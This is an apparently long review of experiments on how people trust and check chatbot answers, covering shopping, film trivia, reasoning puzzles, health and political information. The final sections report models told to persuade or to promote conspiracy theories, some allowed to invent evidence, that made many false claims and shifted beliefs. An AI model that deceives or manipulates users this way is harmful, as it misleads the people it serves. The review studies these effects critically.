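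These results fit Bender's claim that users seldom check answers, but the GPT-3.5 tool also made checking difficult. It showed no sources, so users could only test an answer by asking again. The search group had an advantage the researchers had not expected, because Bing often led people to comparison pages that listed the measurements of both vehicles. Many therefore needed only one or two searches, whereas GPT-3.5 had to produce the same numbers from its training.

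### Small groups and a chosen error

The fifth task shows what happens when a model is wrong, but not how often it is wrong. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 in advance and picked a vehicle that it got wrong. They did not look for a question that would mislead people using Bing, such as one where the top result was out of date. The search group might have done worse on such a question.

The groups were also small. On the fifth task, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy was 34% to 61% in the model group and 76% to 98% in the search group. The search group's reported statistics match 27 correct answers from 29 people, which would make the total 80 participants instead of 90. If the missing ten gave up because searching was slow, those who stayed may have been unusually careful. But even if all ten had been in the search group and chosen wrongly, its accuracy would have been 69%, well above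 the model group's 47%.

Participants received $4 whether or not they chose correctly. Someone spending their own money on a car would probably check more, although Spatharioti and colleagues expect the difference between the groups to persist.

### Colouring the doubtful numbers

The second experiment tested whether a visual warning would make people check. All 120 participants used a model and completed three tasks, the last of which again involved the 4Runner. One group saw plain text, a second saw low-confidence measurements in red, and a third also saw high-confidence ones in green.

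The colours came from token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When writing a vehicle's cargo space, it might give "47" a probability of 90%, or it might spread the probability over several numbers. For a measurement such as 47.2, the researchers used the probability of "47", and for a number below one, such as 0.248, they used the probability of "248". The number appeared in red if this probability was 50% or less and in green if it was higher. OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for GPT-3.5, so the researchers used the older GPT-3 instead.

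On the third task, 26% of the group with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green marks. With about 40 people in each group, the margin of error on these gains is roughly 21 percentage points. The marks probably helped, but the experiment was too small to show whether adding green marks helped further. Accuracy on the two easy tasks was high in all three groups.

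The marks worked by getting people to ask again. Of the 31 participants who saw them and began the third task by asking for the full comparison, 15 made a meaningful follow-up query and the rest accepted the first reply. On the second task, where the first answer was usually right, only 5 of 24 followed up. In the plain-text group, 19 people began both tasks by asking for the full comparison. Only two of them followed up on either task, and all 19 got the third task wrong.

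The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct measurements in hidden instructions for every query except the first one on the third task. Red marks therefore appeared mostly where the model was likely to be wrong, and asking again helped by design, because the second query included the correct measurements. The result shows how people respond to a useful warning, but not whether token probabilities can provide one.

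### When the colours are less informative

A token probability measures how likely a model is to produce certain digits next, and a wrong number can have a high probability. If many web pages gave the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, a model could repeat that figure and assign it a high probability, so the tool would colour it green. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes the same weakness in methods that sample several answers and flag whatever varies between them. These methods show the least uncertainty when the model makes the same false claim every time. Readers may also assume that someone has checked the unmarked text.

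A low probability, however, does not always mean that a fact is in doubt, because the model may be choosing between two equally good words. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) notes that people can interpret the highlighting properly only if they know it reflects uncertainty about tokens, not meaning. Few users are likely to know this. In eight interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to.

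Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested highlighting without ensuring that it was informative. They showed 192 people answers to eight difficult medical questions, which GPT-4o mini had written in advance and half of which were wrong. One group saw the words highlighted in red, with a darker shade for less probable words. This group agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for a group that saw no highlighting, but both groups were right about 65% of the time. The highlighting made people more willing to accept answers but did not help them tell which were wrong.

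Differences between the two experiments could explain their opposite results. Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only the numbers that decided the choice, while Villavicencio and colleagues also shaded ordinary words, which some participants called "visual noise". The medical questions were also hard to check. One participant reported carefully verifying answers through web searches and still got only half of them right. Highlighting seems most likely to help when it marks the actual errors and the reader can easily correct them.

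Highlighting can also make people more likely to reject correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it had this effect, although it also reduced overreliance. The SUV experiment could hardly have detected this effect, because most of the correct numbers had high probabilities and so were not red.

Showing people the evidence may work better than showing them how confident the model is. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a source document. Those shown relevant passages from the document worked faster than those who had to read all of it, and judged the answers about as well. Those shown a model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also fast, but trusted the explanation too much and made more mistakes.

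### What may carry over to newer chatbots

The error about the 4Runner was specific to one model, and the benefit of splitting up the question probably was too, since current chatbots do this themselves when they search the web. In *Look It Up* (2025), Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 243 of 681 questions correctly without web search and 505 with it. Searching turned only 33 correct answers into wrong ones. But 176 answers were still wrong, and anyone who relied on them would have been in the same position as the participants who got the wrong cargo space.

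The findings about people are more likely to hold as models improve. Participants accepted an answer when nothing on the screen cast doubt on it, and their reliability ratings did not reflect the errors. A better model makes fewer errors, but it does not make people better at noticing those that remain.

A larger experiment with ChatGPT supports both points. Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *A New Era of Online Search?*, had about 1,500 Americans use either ChatGPT or Google to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks according to set criteria. ChatGPT users were faster and more often right. The accuracy gap was especially wide for theme parks, where 59% of ChatGPT users chose correctly, compared with 39% of Google users, according to the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*. Unlike in the SUV experiment, the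 researchers did not choose a task because the model got it wrong, so the result is better evidence of the tools' overall accuracy on choices of this kind.

Checking was still rare. Only 12% of ChatGPT users visited another website, compared with 73% of Google users, even though 41% of those who used ChatGPT to choose a theme park got it wrong. Checking also seems rare outside the laboratory. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) analysed 98 diary entries by ChatGPT users and found only seven instances of someone checking the information's accuracy.

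Other studies found a less clear preference for the model. Participants in Kaiser and colleagues' experiment said they would rather use Google for future searches, partly out of habit and trust. The SUV experiment had removed the effect of familiar brands by calling its tools "experimental". However, Schätzle, Walenta and colleagues' *From Search to Dialogue*, a study of 120 people learning about an Ethiopian river and the okapi, found that participants were more satisfied with ChatGPT than with Google.

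Chat may also lose its speed advantage when people do not know exactly what they want. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to find an event they would like to attend among roughly 4,000 listed on Ticketmaster. One in 20 participants won money or a ticket to the event they had chosen, which gave everyone a reason to choose well. One group used menus and a search box, another used a chatbot, and a third had both.

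People with only the chatbot took 3.6 minutes on average, compared with 2.8 for those with menus, and were less satisfied with the event they chose (5.3 out of 7 against 5.9). The group with both tools did about as well as the group with menus. Chat worked as well as the other tools for people looking for a particular artist, venue or team. Those who were browsing had no menu showing what was available, so they asked for things they already had in mind, including some that were not in the catalogue. They also often picked an event near the top of the list. Chat therefore did worse in open-ended searches, where Spatharioti and colleagues had expected language models to have an even greater advantage.

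The results were similar whether the chatbot used GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. In every case, the same separate system found the events and the model only wrote the text that accompanied the list, so the results do not show whether better models would improve the search.

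## Wrong answers and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Participants in the SUV experiment had to choose one of two vehicles, even if they doubted the numbers they had found. In ordinary life, people can also say "I don't know". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI advice makes people less willing to do this. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total and deliberately chose questions that their model almost always got wrong.

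### Six questions about films

Every experiment used the same six questions about small visual details in films. They included the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Few people write about such details online, so a model that learned mostly from text tends to make up an answer. The researchers used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash. In three replies about Agatha, it described finger waves, two coiled braids above her ears and loose waves past her shoulders. In the film she wears a braid around her head like a crown.

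People who consult a model that is usually right have less reason to say "I don't know", because they have probably just learned the answer. But if almost all the advice is wrong and people still say "I don't know" less often, better information cannot be the reason, and they cannot benefit from following the advice.

Participants typed their answers and could decline any question. The researchers counted a blank, an "I don't know" or random typing as suspended judgment, but they counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

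### Fewer admissions of ignorance

In Study 1a, which had 314 participants, people who could press a button to send the question to the model suspended judgment on 6% of questions, compared with 36% for people without the button. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b, with 310 participants, the button showed one of three stored replies instead. In that study, people suspended judgment on 3% of questions with AI and 44% without.

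Studies 2, 3 and 4 each had more than 800 participants and also tested the effect of money. About half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
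| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Study 2 also asked people how confident they were after each question. Unpaid participants with AI reported average confidence of 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without it, although the group with AI was right only about a third as often. The confidence question, which Study 3 left out, may have encouraged guessing, which would explain why fewer people suspended judgment in Study 2 than in the other experiments.

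In Study 4, the advice appeared beside every question automatically, as an AI Overview does above search results. Suspended judgment fell about as much as it had when people could choose whether to see the advice. Having that choice had made little difference to how much advice people saw, since unpaid participants in Studies 2 and 3 had asked for it on more than five of the six questions.

### How much knowledge the advice displaced

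Participants with AI scored about as well as they would have by copying every reply. Of the 18 stored replies, one counted as correct (a green turtle in the animated film *Momo*), and another could count if the participant wrote only "white" (a white football shirt with dark blue trim). Copying every reply would have given an average score between 6% and 11%, and the unpaid AI groups scored between 7% and 11%.

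People with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that some participants abandoned answers they knew, or could have worked out, for a confident wrong suggestion. The marking may exaggerate this loss, because people who knew nothing could score with a vague guess such as "a car" for Monica's vehicle or "green", "brown" or "blue" for the turtle. Someone who copied the model's more precise "Fiat 500" got no credit. Some of the lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

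### Paying people to be right

Before running Studies 2 to 4, the researchers predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that AI advice would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments supported the prediction. They also predicted that money would increase suspended judgment among people without AI. This effect was clear only in Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule.

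The experiments were not precise enough to establish Marcoccia and colleagues' conclusion that AI and money acted largely independently. In Study 3, money raised the rate of suspended judgment by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it. The margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 8 points, so AI could have weakened the effect of money considerably without the experiment detecting it.

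Payment made people more selective about the advice. Paid participants asked for it on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. In Study 4 everyone saw the advice, but payment still doubled the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so people must have rejected more of it. The researchers take this as a sign that AI reduces people's willingness, but not their ability, to use their own judgment.

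The effect of payment was still modest. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that payment raised suspended judgment from 3% to 8%, but these figures come from different experiments. Within Study 3, payment raised it from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among paid participants without AI. Under the payment rule in Study 2, people with AI would have lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 7 cents for people without it. The basic fee for taking part was 30 pence.

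### A lower threshold or higher confidence

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that seeing a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for responding, so they answer with less certainty than they would otherwise require. Their results fit equally well with another explanation, that the threshold may stay the same while the advice makes people more confident, so more of their answers meet it.

When a correct answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is the better choice whenever a person is more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants who received AI advice reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, so their mistake was believing the advice, not choosing to answer, which was usually the better choice by their own estimate.

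If advice makes people overconfident, they need to know when a model is likely to fail. If it instead lowers how confident they need to be before answering, a visible "I don't know" option might help more. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet separate trust in the model from other causes, such as a feeling that it is easier to commit to an answer when one is available.

### Whether the participants were unreasonable

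The researchers argue that following the advice cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was not reliable. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what people know at the time. Participants never saw the model's name, and each saw only one of the three stored replies to a question, so they could not notice that the replies contradicted one another. Few people know that models are weak on visual details in films, and participants had reason to expect a correct answer if chatbots had usually been right before.

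The result is also striking compared with earlier research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. However, people in such studies start with their own estimate. The participants in Studies 1b to 4 lived in the United States, and many had probably never seen an Italian comedy or known what Monica drives. Without an opinion of their own, they had less reason to resist the model's answer.

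On 9 July 2026 the researchers asked three newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the six questions. All three correctly described Agatha's braids, the red and white uniform and the pet cat in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. People who followed any of these models would have scored higher than those who had no AI, and most of the missing "I don't know" replies would have become correct answers. Saying "I don't know" is useful when the alternative is a false belief, but it is no better than a well-founded answer.

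All three newer models still misidentified Monica's vehicle, a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5's answer was a scooter, Gemini's was that she had no car of her own, and Claude's was a different Toyota, the Auris. Someone who asked only one of them would have received a plausible answer with no sign that the others differed. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when advice is usually correct. They may well do so more, since a good record gives them more reason to trust the advice, and the remaining errors would then be harder to catch.

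### An assistant that was right half the time

An experiment has to include both good and bad advice to show what people gain from one and lose from the other. Shaw and Nave (2026), at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, did this in three experiments with 1,372 people, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

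Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think it costs 10. For each problem, an assistant based on GPT-4o followed hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

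In the first experiment, 238 people could consult the assistant and 121 could not. Those without it solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly, even though they consulted it on only about half the problems. When they consulted it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

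The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm than the four-in-five figure, which may include people the assistant did not mislead. Its wrong answer was the one many people would have reached alone, and people without the assistant got more than half the problems wrong. Some of those who "surrendered" may have worked on the problem, made the usual mistake and then seen the assistant give the same answer.

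That loss of 14 percentage points was smaller than the 25-point gain from correct advice. If people followed correct and incorrect advice equally readily, an assistant that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised their average score. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and can be the best policy when a system outperforms the person using it.

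Confidence was a less useful guide. People with the assistant were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for people without it, and those who received more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each problem, and their ratings did not differ significantly between problems with correct and incorrect advice. Within those problems, however, people were somewhat more likely to be right when they were more confident.

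### Time pressure and feedback

A second experiment limited some of its 485 participants to 30 seconds per problem. Time pressure lowered scores with and without the assistant. Among participants with the time limit, those who consulted the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of the problems when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, while those who hardly used it solved 34.0%. A fast answer is therefore most useful to people in a hurry, but they also have the least time to notice that it is wrong.

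In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they requested, compared with 20.0% for the other group. They also followed slightly more of the correct advice, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than simply trusting all of it less.

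Wrong advice still lowered scores. These participants solved 64.2% of problems when the assistant was unavailable, 45.5% when it was wrong and 81.0% when it was right. By the same calculation as before, the assistant would have had to be right about 53% of the time to improve their average score. An assistant must be more reliable to help people who can already do more on their own.

The improvement was larger than any Marcoccia and colleagues achieved with money alone, and feedback may explain the difference. Shaw and Nave introduced feedback and rewards together, so their experiment cannot separate the effects. In everyday use, people seldom get feedback within seconds of reading a wrong date or measurement.

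Participants who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed it less often. Shaw and Nave did not record when people declined to answer, so their experiments cannot show whether advice that is right half the time reduces "I don't know" answers as much as the film advice did.

### Whether a conversational manner makes false answers more credible

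The film experiments used short, factual replies, but chatbots often write in a friendlier and more personal way, which could make a false statement more convincing. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a list, received false information in either a more or a less conversational style, and rated its credibility.

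People found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. The journal article attributes the effect to people believing less strongly that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. Liao and Sundar's earlier conference abstract on the same experiment attributed it to social presence, the impression of dealing with another person.

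The experiment also compared four ways of handling verification. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second had to click a button to check whether evidence supported the reply before continuing, a third could click it if they wished, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not reduce trust. People who clicked the button found the false information less credible, and nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it. By comparison, only 12% of ChatGPT users in the smartphone and theme park experiment visited another website, although that took more effort than clicking a button.

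People who choose to check may be more sceptical from the start, so their lower ratings do not prove that checking changed their minds. Requiring randomly chosen participants to click avoids this problem. Another limitation is that everyone received false information, so a tool that made people doubt every reply would have looked just as successful as one that helped them tell true replies from false ones.

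### Warmth and the decision to verify

Credibility ratings do not show whether people would check an answer if they could search the web. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 participants answer six multiple-choice questions alongside a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which suggested the right answer to three questions and a wrong one to the other three. Participants could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

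Roughly half the participants saw neutral replies. The others saw the same content in a warm style, with emojis, an opening that called the question "amazing" and an offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm version 5.66 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 4.78 for the neutral one. The difference was modest because they found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm.

Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy or on whether people asked the chatbot a follow-up question, consulted another AI tool or opened an ordinary web page. The estimates were imprecise, so warmth could still have substantially increased or reduced checking.

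When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance without people noticing. The evidence is weak, because this was the only significant effect of warmth in nine statistical models. The estimated effect was also almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may make people agree more often in general, which would help them with correct answers about as much as it hurt them with wrong ones.

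### Who checks, and what checking achieves

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended far more on the person than on the chatbot's style. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Participants were not detectably more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. Almost none of the pages they opened came from the chatbot's links, although a link can make people trust an answer even if they don't follow it.

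Visiting more ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate, which matches the near-zero correlation between checking and correctness in *Blending Queries and Conversations*. This may be partly because Yazan and colleagues wrote most of the questions around facts on which web sources conflict or mislead. One question was which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several websites wrongly call it the first. Someone who checked the chatbot's wrong answer could easily find a page that confirmed it. This would rarely happen with a search for a shop's opening hours.

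People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. But they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who seeks a second AI opinion. People familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" also gave better answers when the chatbot was wrong, though they didn't check more. This suggests that such knowledge helps people judge what they find.

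These participants probably checked more than most users would. They had a search button on every page and knew that an extension was recording their visits. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they would have to install the extension.

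## Learning about election issues from chatbots and from web search

Many of the experiments described so far gave people wrong answers on purpose, so they do not show whether ordinary chatbots leave people worse informed overall. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this for politics by letting chatbots answer normally. They surveyed 2,499 people after the UK general election of July 2024 and ran randomised trials with another 2,858. On average, people learned about as much from a chatbot as from a search engine.

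### How many voters asked a chatbot

Among survey respondents who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about current affairs or political issues, which corresponds to 13% of eligible voters. Of those who had asked, 89% said the replies were useful and 87% said they seemed accurate.

The paper's abstract places this use in the week before the election, but the survey question covered the previous four weeks. The question also covered current affairs in general, including foreign wars, so some of these people may not have been deciding how to vote. In a separate question about where people had found out about British politics, 9% chose chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search.

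*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looked at what people ask for in political conversations with AI. Seeking information, writing and working through documents made up 89.5% of users' messages, so people sought practical help far more often than they debated politics.

### Researching four issues

In the main trial, 1,147 people each researched two topics chosen at random from climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and others used a search engine. Before and after their research, they rated true and false statements about all four topics on a seven-point scale from disagree to agree. The two topics they did not research served as a comparison, because people may change their ratings simply from answering twice.

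Researching a topic made people believe true statements about it more and false ones less. Luettgau and colleagues estimated that the gap in belief between true and false statements widened by 0.26 log-odds more on researched topics than on others (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). This means that research raised the odds of a higher rating for true statements, relative to false ones, by about 30%. The gain was modest compared with the average gap between true and false statements, which was 0.67 on the same scale, or about one point out of seven.

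The gain was 0.02 larger with chatbots than with search, a negligible difference, and the pattern was similar for all three kinds of model. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, taking 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users. Both tools moved people's political opinions slightly in a progressive direction, by about the same amount.

### How equal the two groups were

The 95% interval for the difference between chatbots and search runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The average gain was 0.26, so search could have been better by about a third of that gain, or chatbots by half of it. The trial does rule out the possibility that chatbots would, on average, teach people nothing or misinform them.

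Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To show that the tools were equivalent, the whole interval would have to fall inside that range, but it extends past both ends. They count this as support for "no difference", which reverses the usual test. A statistical model with no difference between the tools fit the data as well as one that included a difference, but that only means the trial found no sign of a difference.

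The choice of statements also made a difference harder to detect. The researchers took the true ones from reports by think tanks with varied political leanings, and a few were doubtful. One was that renewables provide 50% of UK energy, but that is roughly their share of electricity, not of all energy, where their share is much smaller. One of the "false" statements was that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had minimal effect on death rates, but some researchers have claimed this. A participant who learned the correct facts about either statement would have appeared to become less informed.

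All four topics had been in the news for years, so the models had plenty of text to learn from. The chatbots could not search the web and might have done worse on something a candidate had said the day before. Current chatbots can search the web, and many Google searches now produce an AI Overview, so a similar trial today would partly compare one model with another.

The trial also limited each participant to one kind of tool. CNTI's *Chatbots for News* (2026) found that most chatbot users switch between chatbots, search engines, news sites and official sources. This could help them catch errors, although the studies of checking described earlier give little reason to expect it.

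The UK AI Security Institute concludes in its summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That is reasonable for well-covered issues and chatbots that nobody has told to mislead. However, Luettgau and colleagues measured what people believed, not how many of the answers were wrong, which is the subject of audits such as Jang, McGregor and Neill's *Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit* (2026).

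### Crime, vaccines and a voter guide

Experiments in the United States had similar results. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two nationally representative survey experiments, one on US crime rates and one on vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google Search or no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantially from Google users on either measure. However, people who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the material better than those who used Google. Crime and vaccines also have plenty of reliable material online.

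In an October 2024 experiment reported in *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 Californian voters either the official guide to a ballot measure or a chatbot, based on GPT-4o mini, that took its answers from the guide. Both groups could consult what they were given during a quiz. Chatbot users did 18% better on questions whose answers were deeper in the guide, and answered them 10% faster, but did no better on basic questions. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. In the film experiments, wrong advice had the opposite effect on confidence, so a chatbot's effect on overconfidence probably depends on how good its answers are.

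A week later, both groups took a similar quiz without their tools and got the same average score, so the chatbot had helped people find answers but not remember more of them. Luettgau and colleagues tested participants straight after they had done their research, so the trial can't show how long the gains from either tool lasted. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI made people believe less misinformation but did not make them lastingly better at recognising it.

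### Studies in which chatbots did worse

ChatGPT did much worse than Google when the facts were obscure. In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) asked 50 people in India and 64 in Ireland to find out which LGBTQIA+ politicians had held office in their own country. Half the Indian group used ChatGPT 3.5, which could not search the web, and half used Google. When asked about members of India's state assemblies, only 3 of the 25 ChatGPT users got a correct answer, compared with 24 of the 25 Google users. Of the 22 ChatGPT users who got it wrong, 16 answered that India had never elected such a person and 6 gave invented names.

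Few participants checked ChatGPT's answers, and some found reasons to believe them. One had never heard of the politician ChatGPT named, but reasoned that the claim must be true because the 2021 election fell within the period covered by the model's training data. The samples were small, the participants were young, and the model is now several generations old. A current chatbot would probably find most of these politicians through a web search. The result still shows why a trial on climate change and immigration provides little evidence about chatbot answers on local or little-known politicians.

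In a newer experiment, reported in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, Jaidka and Furniturewala randomly assigned 922 people in the United States and India to news that either GPT-4o or Google News had retrieved, with or without a chatbot to discuss it. People in the GPT-4o groups said they had learned more, but they were worse at telling misinformation from accurate news, particularly when they used the chatbot.

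The articles may have caused this as much as the conversation did. When the researchers ran 80,640 political queries across 11 countries, GPT-4o retrieved less relevant and more controversial articles than Google News did. The sample was also unusual, since about 95% of the Indian participants had a master's degree or a doctorate.

When information is scarce, a chatbot can mislead people less than a search engine does. In the Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, the political scientist Kylan Rutherford describes an experiment on such data voids that compared Google with Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. Both tools increased people's belief in misinformation, but Perplexity increased it much less. A model that reads several weak pages may identify them as implausible, whereas a search engine lists them without comment.

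Even where chatbots do as well as web search, search is not a high standard. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that people tend to search in ways that reflect what they already believe, and that Google, ChatGPT and AI-powered Bing then reinforce those beliefs. For example, someone who asks only about the costs of immigration will mostly read about costs, whichever tool they use.

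### Chatbots told to persuade

Luettgau and colleagues also ran a trial with 1,711 people in which they told GPT-4o either to flatter the user or to argue for a position. Neither instruction measurably changed how much people learned. But they also told the persuasive version to use only accurate information and not to deceive anyone. It argued for one of two opposing positions, chosen at random, and the analysis did not separate them, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

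Kobi Hackenburg, who helped to run these trials, also led a much larger study of persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The study had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

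Factual claims persuaded people better than stories or moral appeals. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could, but they were also less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to provide facts, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. A person would therefore have read more than nine inaccurate claims in a conversation with the model told to provide facts, compared with about two otherwise.

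Training had a similar effect. The researchers built a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

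The persuasion does not seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion depended on the number of claims, and a model that has to produce many may run out of accurate ones. One method, training models to imitate persuasive conversations, made them more accurate but not more persuasive. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

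The participants were paid and talked for nine minutes on average, and few voters may choose to debate a chatbot for that long. Opinions also differ from factual beliefs, because a person can change their mind about rent control without believing anything false.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured factual beliefs directly. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a model that had been told to argue either for or against it. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false. Three experiments with 2,724 people used GPT-4o, and a fourth with 1,272 people used newer models that were explicitly allowed to invent evidence.

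| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

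Standard GPT-4o was about as good at arguing people into a theory as out of it, and its safeguards made little difference. When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2, the other model in the fourth experiment, mostly argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Developers can therefore build a capable model that largely resists such instructions, although the other three companies' models did not resist them.

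Some of the findings suggest that the truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. When a model then corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. That correction came immediately, though, and nobody provides one after an ordinary conversation. In the fourth experiment, arguments against a theory had a much larger effect than arguments for it on what people said they would post on social media. All the participants began undecided, so the results may not apply to people who firmly believe or reject a theory.

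### The same model with different instructions

GPT-4o appears in all three studies. It informed British voters about as well as a search engine did, made many inaccurate claims when told to persuade with facts, and led Americans to believe conspiracy theories when told to promote them. These results are compatible because the studies used the model for different purposes. A person who asks an ordinary chatbot about immigration will usually get an answer meant to inform, but whoever runs a chatbot can give it instructions that users don't see.

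People may not be able to tell the aim from those replies. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people rated the model that promoted the theory as no more biased than the one that argued against it. They also thought the promoting model had better arguments and was more cooperative. Combined ratings from all four experiments favoured the model that argued against the theory, so false arguments are not always more appealing. But the number of false claims the model made had no clear effect on this preference.

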